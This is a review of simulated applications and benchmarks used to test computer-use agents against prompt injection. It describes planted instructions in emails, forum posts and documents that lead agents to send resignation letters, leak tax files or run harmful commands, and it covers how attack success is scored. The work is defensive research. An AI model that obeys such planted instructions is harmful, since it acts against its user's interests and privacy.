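# Simulated application environments for testing and training computer-use agents against prompt injection

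## What is a computer-use agent, and how can text on a screen hijack it?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its interface, much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies offer these agents for everyday tasks such as managing email, booking reservations and ordering groceries. Each agent is built on a large language model, which produces text in response to text and, in most current agents, to images.

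Strangers write much of what a computer-use agent reads, including emails, forum posts, product reviews and shared documents. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in this content, and the agent reads them while doing a task for the user and follows them as if the user had given them. Researchers study these attacks mostly in simulated applications, which imitate real software and which researchers can fill with planted text, inspect and reset.

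*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack and named it indirect prompt injection. Perez and colleagues had already described the direct form, in which the person typing to a model overrides its developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or a mailbox also takes in text from people who never type to it, and they compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. They classified the attacks by delivery route (a public web page, an email to the victim, a snippet the user unwittingly pastes in) and by effect, from data theft and fraud to messages that spread themselves between mailboxes. Their demonstrations on Bing Chat and other applications built on GPT-4 are now dated. Those applications mostly answered questions, whereas a computer-use agent can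 press any button its user can.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle in which an agent works. The user states a task, and the model requests an action, such as a left click at specific screen coordinates. A program outside the model performs the action on a computer, usually a virtual one, and sends back the result, typically a new screenshot. The model reads the result and requests the next action. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop". It runs without further user input until the model answers with a plain message or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The model can also request several actions at once and check the screen only afterwards, so it may complete a consequential operation, such as writing and sending an email, in a single round.

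Many agents write out some reasoning between looking at the screen and acting. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as perception, thought and action, where the thought states the immediate sub-goal, such as opening a terminal window to check who may read a file. According to the paper, this reasoning often shows that an agent is heading towards a risky action before it does anything irreversible.

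Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, a set of six simulated applications, put the loop in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. At step t the application has a state sₜ: every message in the inbox, every calendar event, every setting. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which shows some part of that state. Writing g for the user's goal, the agent draws its next action from a policy π, a probability distribution over possible actions given everything it has seen and done so far:

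aₜ ~ π(aₜ | g, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The action then changes the state from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. An attacker who controls one small piece of the state, such as the body of an email, can attack the agent without access to g or π, as long as that piece appears in a later observation. Because the policy depends on the whole history, a sentence the agent reads at step 3 can still influence step 30, unless the surrounding software has removed it from the history by then.

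Observations come in two main forms. A screenshot is a picture of the screen, and the agent has to find the right button in it and give its position. The browser can also generate an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on the page. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), a paper on web navigation, describes the tree as the page's code with the decoration and scripts removed, which leaves the buttons, links and input fields with their roles, names and states. In an example from an OpenAI developer guide, the tree for a visitor badge form contains only the page's text, a text box labeled "Name" and a button labeled "Create badge".

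An agent that works from the accessibility tree usually picks an element by its identifier, so it doesn't need coordinates. In the text-based set-up of *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), every clickable element has a short code that the agent must use to act. Other researchers supply both the tree and a screenshot. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents (agents confined to a browser), the agent receives both at each step, along with the task, the page's address and its own previous action.

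This choice affects what an attacker can use. An instruction inside a picture can reach an agent that looks at screenshots but may not reach one that reads only text. Conversely, Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could steer Bing Chat even when human readers couldn't see it. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a widely used interface between agents and test websites, lets each agent's developer decide which elements of the tree to filter out, a decision that affects security as well as convenience.

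### A planted instruction in a mail application

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker was OpenAI's own testing system, which planted an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the mailbox and came across the planted email. It sent the resignation on the user's behalf and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

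The email was the injection point, a place in the application where an attacker can put text or images. Calendar invitations, attachments, shared documents and social media posts can serve equally well. The attacker didn't break into the mailbox or exploit faulty code in the browser.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing agents across websites and a desktop, defines a realistic attacker as one who can write only where a site lets ordinary users write, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The attacker cannot change the user's request or the agent's own instructions. The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask, and has to guess which tasks will bring an agent to that page. Some earlier studies gave the attacker control of the entire page, which makes the attack stronger but less likely.

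The harm a hijacked agent can cause depends on what it is allowed to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that works by mouse and keyboard has all the privileges of the logged-in user. If hijacked, it could forward tax documents from a mail account to a stranger, send money from a bank account, or delete files from a cloud drive. On a desktop computer, it could also run system commands that cannot be undone.

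### Why the agent cannot ignore the page

To prevent hijacking, developers train agents to obey their users and treat everything on the page only as information. Early language models learned to follow instructions without learning whose to follow, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). Current agents learn an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer outranks the user and the user outranks anything that arrives through a tool, including web pages.

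The hierarchy depends on labels, which are a weak barrier. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the page and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, with markers showing where each part begins. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these markers. They placed identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Then they applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed. Text written in the style of a user's request still registered mostly as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. They argue that an injection works because the model identifies the source of a passage by its style.

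Even if a model always knew who had written each line, a second difficulty would remain. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) states that the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a colleague's message about Thursday's meeting and enter the new time in the calendar. The new time appears only in the colleague's message, which may also contain a legitimate request, such as to confirm by noon. The agent has to let the message determine what it types into the calendar without letting it determine what the task is, and a sentence's grammar doesn't mark that boundary.

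Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds on a page. Liao and colleagues use tasks in which the user wants help installing unfamiliar software and the agent looks up the steps on a forum. The attacker mixes harmful commands in with the genuine steps. A rule against following instructions from the page would make the agent useless for these tasks, so it has to judge which steps serve the user's purpose.

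### Injection, misuse and honest mistakes

An agent can do the same damage without any attacker. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early browser agent, separates the cases by which party is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful. The model may get a harmless request wrong, as when it emailed the wrong recipient and set a medication reminder for the wrong date in OpenAI's own tests. Or the website may be hostile, which is the prompt injection case.

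If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the user may have wanted to leak it, the agent may have picked the wrong contact, or a planted sentence may have supplied the address. These causes can be distinguished only by the history of the run, and each calls for a different response. An agent should refuse a harmful request entirely. To guard against mistakes, OpenAI had Operator ask for confirmation before it sent an email or completed a purchase, which also slows an attacker down. If the cause is an injection, the user's request is legitimate and the agent should finish it.

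### Refusing and aborting

Refusing an injection therefore means declining the planted instruction and carrying on with the user's task, while aborting means stopping the task. In OpenAI's demonstration, an agent that refused the planted email would have written the out-of-office reply without sending the resignation, and an agent that aborted would have sent neither. Hashmi and colleagues call the first outcome "task-preserving robustness" and ask for it whenever the task remains feasible. An attack can make the task infeasible by spoiling the only copy of a value that the agent needs, and the agent should then stop.

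Many defences can only abort the task. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual design as a monitor that inspects each proposed action and either allows it or replaces it with a stop. Stopping prevents the harm but leaves the task unfinished, and false alarms interrupt tasks that were safe. If an agent halts at every suspicious sentence, anyone who wants to disrupt it can keep it from doing its job by posting a comment.

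A middle option is to ask the user. Anthropic runs classifiers over its agent's screenshots, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. OpenAI gave Operator a separate monitor that paused the run when it suspected an injection on the screen. With either measure, the task can continue only if someone is there to reply, and Anthropic concedes that its version is less suited to unattended work.

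### Why researchers do not simply use live websites

Testing whether an agent would forward a tax document to a stranger requires planting the instruction and letting the agent act. On a live website, other people and their agents could come across the planted text, and a successful attack would send a real email. When OpenAI hired outside testers to attack Operator, it advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and in some cases the testers built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate an attack safely. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of this constraint, the testers' findings might miss the worst risks.

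Live sites also change and block automated visitors. *WebArena* (2023), an early collection of self-contained test websites, avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs, unpredictable edits and altered configurations make it hard to compare agents fairly over time. *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 reconstructed websites, reports both problems in two well-known sets of live-web tasks: bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and site changes had made 22% of those in WebVoyager obsolete. Live-web tests also rarely include pages behind a login, where a user's mail and payment details are.

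A fair test must start from the same state every time, and training must return to that state repeatedly. This is difficult on a live service, where sending an email can't be undone. Liao and colleagues run their desktop inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and restore a saved snapshot after each trial.

Finally, the researcher has to find out what the agent did. The operator of a commercial site keeps its database private, so an outsider can see only what the browser shows. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) had to work around this limit when they rebuilt real websites as test environments in *WebAnything*. A page may show that a message was sent but not who else received a copy. In the applications of Ullrich and colleagues, the researcher can read the complete list of messages and calendar events after every step. Not every simulation allows this, because some don't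 run real code and instead use a model to predict what the next screen would look like.

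## How are simulated applications built, and what can a researcher change in them?

Simulated applications that run real code, known as executable environments, range from a single test page to a whole desktop computer. Before using one, a researcher needs to know what software it runs, how to reset it to its starting state, and how to inspect its state after the agent finishes. More realistic environments require more memory and labour, and are usually harder to alter precisely.

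### Small test pages and a common interface

MiniWoB++, released in 2018, is a collection of miniature web pages, each with one short task such as filling in a form. Each page runs entirely in the browser, and its own code generates a new variant of the task at each restart and scores the result, so a reset takes almost no time. Ullrich and colleagues judge that such pages need as few computing resources as their own OpenApps but are less realistic. The pages keep no lasting accounts, so an attacker has little to steal or damage.

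BrowserGym lets one agent work in many web environments. At each step it supplies a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and it accepts an action from a fixed list. The agent can click an element by its identifier or a point by its coordinates, type, upload a file, switch tabs, go to a web address or send the user a message. It can also end the run by reporting that the task is infeasible, which gives it a formal way to abort if it spots an injection. Some agents learned other commands in training, so Ullrich and colleagues had to write a translator for UI-TARS, an open model that works only from screenshots.

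An agent that can go to any address can leave the simulation. In OpenApps, some agents opened outside websites, including the home page of a mapping library. A researcher who plants hostile instructions therefore has to block the outside network, or a hijacked agent could reach a real service.

### Self-hosted copies of websites

The WebArena sites are complete web applications with their own servers and databases. They include a shop, the shop's administration panel and a copy of GitLab, a service for hosting code. Each runs in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. After the agent attempts a task, a checking program reads the outcome from the site, its database or the final page. To reset a site, the researcher discards the container and starts a new one from the stored original. VisualWebArena (2024) keeps this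 design and adds tasks that depend on pictures, set in a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site.

These sites include places where strangers normally write, such as reviews, forum posts and comments on code. Their accounts also have different permissions. An agent logged in as a shopper can place an order, while one in the administration panel can change the shop itself, so the same injected instruction can cause very different damage.

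Ullrich and colleagues estimate that a full clone of one website needs over 100 GB of memory, but Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, measured about 2.1 GB of memory and 6.8 GB of additional storage for each WebArena environment with eight running at once. The larger figure probably refers to stored disk images rather than working memory. By either estimate, running hundreds of copies in parallel requires a large server.

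Complexity also limits what a researcher can vary. To move a button or rewrite every product page in a full clone, a researcher has to change a large body of someone else's code. Ullrich and colleagues argue that studies of web agents tend to explain failures with anecdotes because nobody could change one feature of the site and rerun the task.

REAL (Garg and colleagues, 2025) consists of replicas of well-known commercial websites. The replicas are deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same pages. A fresh session restores the starting data. A program checks the site's state to grade tasks that require changing something, and a language model grades the answers to tasks that require finding information.

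### Virtual machines with real desktop software

OSWorld (2024) runs an entire operating system, usually Linux, inside a virtual machine. The agent works with ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser, LibreOffice, the Thunderbird mail program and the VS Code editor. The researcher restores a snapshot of the machine, and a set-up script then adds the files and settings for the task. After the run, a program written for that task examines the resulting files or settings.

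A desktop allows attacks that cross from one program to another, such as a web page that leads the agent to run a command in a terminal. Liao and colleagues needed this combination of programs for their tests. The main drawback is the human labour required. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours each. A researcher can put anything in a mailbox or a folder, but can change little about how LibreOffice looks beyond its own themes and the screen size.

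### OpenApps: applications set by configuration files

OpenApps (Ullrich et al., ICLR 2026) has six working applications: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, maps, a code editor and a shop. They are written in Python and appear to the agent as pages in a browser. The researcher controls them through YAML files, which are plain text files that list settings and their values.

One part of the calendar's file sets the colours, fonts, spacing and button shapes. Another lists the events, each with a title, date, description, link, location and invitees. Separate entries set the hint visible inside a form field and the label for that field in the accessibility tree, so a researcher can change what a text-reading agent receives without changing the picture on the screen, or the reverse. The settings are independent, so ten values for each of three settings give a thousand versions of the calendar.

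Each run starts from its own copy of the complete starting state, which makes resets exact. The state remains readable throughout. With sₜ for the state at step t and s_target for the state that the task should produce, the reward is

r = 1 if sₜ = s_target, and r = 0 otherwise.

A state check is a deterministic program that inspects the application to see what changed. Many state checks test only for the requested change, so an agent that buys the right flight and also sends the user's card details to a stranger would pass. Comparing the full state catches the extra message if it went through one of the six simulated applications. A score of 0 does not distinguish an agent that was hijacked from one that clicked the wrong thing, so an injection test needs a second check for whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

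The hardware demands are small. Ullrich and colleagues report that one instance needs a single processor and less than 10 MB of memory. But Hugging Face's *OpenApp Environment*, a packaged version for training, comes as a 5.7 GB Docker image, and its documentation recommends at least 6 GB of memory. The package includes the Chromium browser and the libraries that drive it, which an agent needs to see the applications. The environment's observations also contain the current state of every application, which a developer has to withhold so that the agent can't read information that no user could see on the screen.

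### How far success moved between versions

The experiments measured reliability, meaning whether an agent that completes a task in one version of an application also completes it in another. Ullrich and colleagues chose 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list or forwarding a message, and wrote several phrasings of each. They prepared a default version of the six applications and seven variants, each of which changed one setting across all six. Three variants changed the appearance (a dark theme, black and white, and a hard-to-read script font), and four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial text). Seven agents produced more than 10,000 runs in total.

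The best-known result concerns Kimi-VL, a small open model, whose success ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. That calculation leaves out the tasks that Kimi-VL never solved in any version. Over all 15 tasks, the range was 29% to 2%. The corresponding figures for the other agents show how much the effect depends on the model:

| Agent | Lowest average success | Highest average success |
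|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| GPT-4o, a 2024 model | 78% (default) | 84% (script font) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (script font) |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2% (German; adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |
| LLaVA-v1.6, a 2024 model | 0% (three content versions) | 4% (black and white) |

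All of these models are well behind the current frontier. The scores of the two strongest changed least in relative terms, while LLaVA-v1.6's success rate was already near zero and could hardly fall. Results on a single task can vary more than the averages. GPT-4o forwarded a message in 43% of runs with the script font and in none with German text. Claude 4 Sonnet completed the same task in 20% of runs with the dark theme and in all runs with long descriptions. Each of these results seems to come from only a handful of runs, so some of the variation is chance.

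Ullrich and colleagues compared the spread of results within a single version with the spread across all versions to separate chance from the effect of the version. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a single version. The settings can also interact. With the dark theme, UI-TARS succeeded in 61% of runs at a screen resolution of 1280 × 720 but in 6% at 1920 × 1080, although it did better at the higher resolution with the default theme.

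The agents' behaviour changed as well as their success rates. UI-TARS got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often in the dark theme. Qwen2.5-VL opened an application unrelated to the task in 3% of default runs and in 40% to 45% of runs with long or adversarial text.

Injection research needs a control for every attack, with the same task in the same version of the application but without the planted text. An agent that can't find the send button in a dark theme will also fail to send what an attacker requests, so a low attack success rate would reflect its trouble using the interface rather than resistance to the attack.

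### Hostile text in OpenApps

OpenApps includes hostile content. The experiments used misleading and adversarial descriptions, and one adversarial text was a banner stating that the task was already complete. The official documentation, Facebook Research's *Building Blocks for Digital Agents Research*, also lists a launch option that adds adversarial pop-ups.

Adversarial text cut Kimi-VL's average success rate from 21% to 2% and UI-TARS's from 41% to 23%. Claude 4 Sonnet stayed at 75%, and GPT-4o went from 78% to 81%. These steady scores do not show that the two stronger models resist prompt injection. Ullrich and colleagues did not report an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A banner marking the task as finished is meant to make the agent stop, and an agent that ignores it might still obey a planted request to forward a private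 message.

A researcher could put a real attack in the same files. An event description or a message from a contact is a natural place for the injection, and the researcher could then read the application's state to check whether the agent obeyed. Ullrich and colleagues propose using OpenApps for adversarial training and for collecting examples of risky behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in real software.

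### Generating applications automatically

Six applications are enough for a test, but with so few in training, an agent may learn the quirks of the software instead of the general skill. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *GUI-GENESIS* that reinforcement learning needs one million to ten million steps. A single step in a real application often takes several seconds, and they estimate that running 100 cloud copies in parallel costs about $24,000 a day. During 2026, several groups began using code-writing models to build both the applications and the programs that check the results.

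Zhang and colleagues' InfiniteWeb builds a website from a short description, such as an online bookstore, and a picture of a real site's design. A language model generates tasks that a visitor might have, then derives one shared specification of the data and functions from them so that separately written pages stay compatible. It then writes the tests and the code in parallel and repairs the code until the tests pass. For example, if the only products under $50 are priced at $29.99 and $45, a test confirms that a search for items under $50 returns exactly those two. The finished site keeps its data in the browser's own storage, where a generated checker reads it. Each site costs about $1.93 and takes around 20 minutes to build. Removing the test-and-repair loop lowered the sites' score on a benchmark of working functions from 85.6% to 80.6%.

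The checker also records intermediate steps, such as a search made or an item placed in the cart, and gives partial credit for them. Partial credit helps training methods that learn by comparing several attempts at one task, because they learn nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Out of 4,000 generated tasks, an early agent's attempts received different scores on 174 with all-or-nothing rewards and on 767 with partial credit.

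Cao and colleagues copied existing software. They had an agent attempt a task in a real mini-app on the Chinese platform WeChat and recorded the app's screens and the agent's actions. Even a failed attempt showed the app's design and how its pages connect. A model then built a small web application for that one task, with a local database in place of the company's servers and a reward function that reads the application's data. In the training experiments, these copies responded ten times faster than the real applications and saved over $28,000 for each pass through the tasks.

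Before an application entered the training pool, the model had to write a script that carried out the ideal sequence of actions and confirmed that it earned the reward. This proves that success pays, but it doesn't prove that failure doesn't. Cao and colleagues illustrate their reward with an order for a beef burger without onions:

r = α · [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) · [the cart contains no onion],

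where each bracket equals 1 if true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions scores 0.5. So does an empty cart, because it contains no onion, and an agent could collect half the reward by doing nothing. The formula is only a simplified example, but it shows how easily a generated checker can be wrong while passing its test.

Both systems save effort by making only the task-relevant functions work. This can mislead injection research, because a hijacked agent leaves the expected path. If a planted instruction tells it to delete the account and the generated site has no working delete function, the attack fails even if the agent complies. The specification therefore has to include the attacker's goal from the start, along with the user's.

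Other groups separate the applications from the tasks. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), many tasks share a pool of resettable web applications. Coding agents produce each task's instruction, set-up and reward function together and verify them as a unit. The training environments in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) share an interface for inserting, inspecting and resetting state, and for keeping parallel sessions separate. An injection test could use the insertion function to plant a message.

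### Writing and repairing the checkers

Real desktop programs are harder to check than generated websites, because each stores its state differently. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides checkers for 33 desktop applications and uses them in 1,000 tasks. For each application, a coding agent first lists everything that a script could reliably inspect, such as document contents, preferences, bookmarks and history. It then finds a way to read each item, such as a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's programming interface, or the small database where many programs keep their settings. The agent uses these to write about 18 commands per application that return the state in a structured form. It tests the commands against the running software and repairs the ones that fail.

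A model then proposes user goals for the tasks without seeing the list of commands, so that the tasks don't drift towards whatever is easy to check. The system matches each goal to existing commands or writes new ones. Every task starts in a fresh sandbox with its files in place and has about seven checks. The reward is the fraction of checks passed. GPT-5.4, the best agent tested, passed 88.4% of the checks on average but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

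A checker can pass its own tests and still misjudge real runs. To find such errors, Wei and colleagues had a strong agent attempt 450 easy calibration tasks, then compared the checker's result for each requirement with a language model's assessment of the run. The two differed on 159 tasks. The checker was wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic procedure fixed it in 68 of those cases. The procedure could change only the checker and its documentation, not the recorded run or the goal. On a separate set of 120 tasks that people had also graded, the checkers' agreement with the human grades rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

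A model judge, a language model that reads the run and grades it, agreed with the human graders on 95 of the 120 tasks, while the repaired checkers agreed on 113. The judge's mistakes often involved details that are tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. Some visual requirements are also hard to check with code. In a diagram editor, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly joins the right boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with such requirements from the benchmark.

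OpenComputer checks only the outcomes that a task lists, whereas OpenApps compares the entire state. An agent that finished a spreadsheet correctly and also emailed it to an attacker could receive a full score in OpenComputer unless someone had added a check for outgoing mail. The inspection commands make such a check fairly easy to write, but the researcher has to anticipate the need for it.

### Making copies cheap enough for training

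Training runs many attempts in parallel, and each needs its own mailbox, shopping cart or files. The usual method starts a complete copy of the software for every attempt. Yan and colleagues observed that the copies differ only in what the agents have changed. Their system starts the software once and keeps a private record of changes for each attempt. Writing b for the original data and δᵢ for the changes made in attempt i, the agent sees

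Vᵢ = b ⊕ δᵢ,

the original with its own changes laid on top. To reset an attempt, the system replaces δᵢ with a clean record. To branch, it makes a second record that starts from the same point and then diverges.

Branching would suit injection experiments. A researcher could run an agent until just before it opens a message, split the run in two, and plant an instruction in only one branch. Both branches would start from the same application state, which removes much of the chance variation that affects comparisons between separate runs.

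When attempts share software, an instruction planted in one could leak into another and contaminate a control run, a risk that separate containers avoid. The private records prevent such leaks only if they cover every place where the application can write, including browser profiles, caches and search indexes. During a reset, the system also holds back new requests, waits for pending ones to finish and switches all the parts at once. In 100 stress tests, this procedure never mixed old and new state, while a direct switch mixed them every time. Yan and colleagues say that isolation still needs testing with a wider range of changes to the data.

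With eight environments running at once, the system completed 2.2 times as many attempts per second as Docker on WebArena, 3.1 times as many on OSWorld and 6.2 times as many on VisualWebArena. Memory for each WebArena environment fell from about 2,100 to 460 MB. The gains varied by application, and resetting WebArena's shop was only 3% faster.

The cheaper, shared system is a faithful substitute only if it leaves scores roughly unchanged. Yan and colleagues ran four models on the three benchmarks under both systems, and all twelve scores were higher under the shared one. Most differences were small, but one model rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. That ten-point gap suggests either large chance variation or some difference in what the agent encountered. The training comparison is more reassuring, because two copies of a small Qwen model, one trained under each system, scored within 0.6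 percentage points of each other on all three benchmarks.

### What a researcher can control

Timing and permissions matter for prompt injection, but they are the controls with the least ready-made support. Timing determines when a planted instruction appears, for example in a message that arrives after the agent has started work, and permissions determine what a hijacked agent could do with the user's account. The settings that Ullrich and colleagues describe for OpenApps cover neither. All of these environments run real code, so a researcher can add such controls, and the table uses "custom code" to mark where they would have to.

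| Control | Small test pages (MiniWoB++) | Website copies (WebArena, VisualWebArena, REAL) | Desktop software (OSWorld, OpenComputer) | Configured applications (OpenApps) | Generated applications (InfiniteWeb, GUI-Genesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Edit the page | Hard to change in full clones | Themes and screen size | Settings for colours, fonts and spacing | Design image or recorded screens |
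| Content | Random variants | Database entries | Documents, mail, files | Settings, including language and misleading text | Generated to fit the task |
| User data | Very little | Accounts and order histories | Profiles, mailboxes, folders | Events, messages, to-do items | Generated with the site |
| Injection point | Custom code | Reviews, posts, comments | Emails, files, web pages | Any text field; ready-made hostile text and pop-ups | Must be in the specification |
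| Timing | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code |
| Permissions | None | Site accounts and roles | System accounts and file access | Custom code | Custom code |
| Reset | Restart the page | New container or session; private record in CUA-Sandbox | Snapshot or fresh sandbox; private record in CUA-Sandbox | Fresh copy of the starting state | Reload the starting data |
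| Checker | Built into the page | Query of the site or its database | Program per task, or shared inspection commands | Comparison of the full state | Generated with the application |

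## How is a prompt-injection test set up and scored?

A prompt-injection test combines a user's task, an attacker's goal, an injection point, assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Changing any of these can change the result, so an attack success rate means little without them.

### AgentDojo's design

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains four environments: an office suite with mail, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack chat workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day, and 27 injection tasks, or attacker's goals, such as emailing the user's security code to a stranger. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks give 240 cases, and the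 four environments together give 629.

The data in each environment contain placeholders where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each test case, the software puts the attack text into placeholders that the agent will have to read and leaves realistic content around it. It chooses these placeholders using the user task's reference solution, a list of steps that complete the task. After the run, one check of the environment's state determines whether the agent completed the user's task, and another determines whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

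AgentDojo has no screen. The agent calls functions, such as one that searches the calendar, and receives text in return, so it never has to find a button or scroll down to the planted text. AgentDojo's test design also suits computer-use agents, but the rates measured there may not carry over to them.

### What the attacker knows and controls

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates what an attacker knows about the model from what the attacker knows about the situation. An attacker may have the model's weights, or may only be able to send it text and read the replies. The attacker may know the exact task and data, or may have to write one injection that works across many tasks.

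Small changes in an attack's wording can affect its success rate. In AgentDojo's tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an attack that addressed the user and the model by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases, compared with 45.8% for one that named neither. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%.

A test can also assume that the attacker has correctly guessed the user's request. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the attackers don't know the request, but the researchers chose cases in which it matched the attacker's guess. The resulting rates therefore apply when the attacker guesses well, and would overstate the risk from a randomly chosen page.

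### What counts as success

Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to delete a project, and the agent opens the project's settings but fails to delete it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) would count this as a successful attack, because the agent abandoned the user's task. Liao and colleagues would count it only towards the attempt rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal. *LivePI* (2026), another injection benchmark, separately records whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

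An invented example shows how the main measures fit together. A researcher tests a mail agent on 100 tasks and runs each task twice from the same starting state. One run is clean, and the other contains a planted instruction to forward a tax document to a stranger. In the clean runs, the agent completes 90 tasks, wrongly declines 4 and makes mistakes in 6. The attacked runs end like this:

| Invented example | User's task finished | User's task unfinished | Total |
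|---|---|---|---|
| Document forwarded | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Document not forwarded | 68 | 20 | 88 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

In 9 of the 88 runs where the document stayed private, the agent began to forward it but failed. The rates are then:

| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs that achieve the attacker's goal | 12% |
| Attempt rate | Attacked runs in which the agent pursues that goal, successfully or not | 21% |
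| Clean completion | Clean runs that complete the user's task | 90% |
| Completion under attack | Attacked runs that complete the user's task | 73% |
| False refusal rate | Harmless tasks that the agent wrongly declines | 4% |

AgentDojo has a stricter version of completion under attack, which doesn't count a run as completed if it had harmful side effects. The agent scores 68% on this version because in 5 runs it finished the user's task but also leaked the document.

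The attack success rate doesn't show whether an agent refused an injection or aborted the task. An agent that stopped at every email would score a perfect 0%. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that aborted the run whenever it flagged a tool's output. The detector cut GPT-4o's attack success rate to 8%, but task completion under attack fell from 50% to 21%. Some of the aborted runs contained attacks, so researchers need runs without injections to count false alarms.

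The clean runs should include some instructions in the data that the agent ought to follow. Otherwise, an agent can do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a safeguard, includes helpful third-party instructions for this purpose.

### Why an incompetent agent can look safe

For an attack to succeed, the agent has to read the planted text, try to follow it and manage to carry it out:

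P(success) = P(reads) × P(tries, if it reads) × P(finishes, if it tries)

Only the middle factor measures resistance, so an agent that does badly on either of the others can look safe. Among the 2024 models tested in AgentDojo, Command R+ completed 25% of the clean tasks and had an attack success rate of about 1%, while GPT-4o completed 69% and had an attack success rate of 48%. *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, calls this pattern "security by incompetence".

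Liao and colleagues inspected 50 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. The agent reached the planted text in 35 runs, pursued the attacker's goal in 32 of those and achieved it in 25. The attack success rate was therefore 50%, although the agent ignored the injection in only 3 of the 35 runs that reached it.

One remedy is to start the agent at the page with the injection. When Liao and colleagues did this, the attack success rate on the same tasks rose to 100% for Claude and from 10% to 46% for OpenAI's Operator. Trouble with navigation explains little of Operator's increase, since it failed to reach the page in only 4 of the 50 full runs, while its safety monitor stopped 30. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had picked these 50 tasks for their high attack success rates when agents started at the injected page.

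Matched clean runs, as in the invented example, are another remedy. They show whether the agent can do the user's task, but not whether it can do the attacker's. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the injection tasks as ordinary user requests. If the agent can't email a security code when the user asks, its failure to email one for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the injection.

The user's task also has to make the agent read the planted text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could complete a WASP task, posting a fixed comment on a software issue, without reading the description that contained the attack. They changed the task so that the right comment depended on whether the description mentioned critical data loss. They also strengthened the attacks, because the originals no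 longer worked on recent models. Claude Sonnet 4, with no added defence, then carried out the attacker's goal in 17% of runs. It completed 100% of the tasks without an attack and 97% of those with one, so inability to do the user's task can't explain the failed attacks. Nikolić and colleagues treat the 17% as a lower bound, since better attacks might succeed more often.

### State checks and model judges

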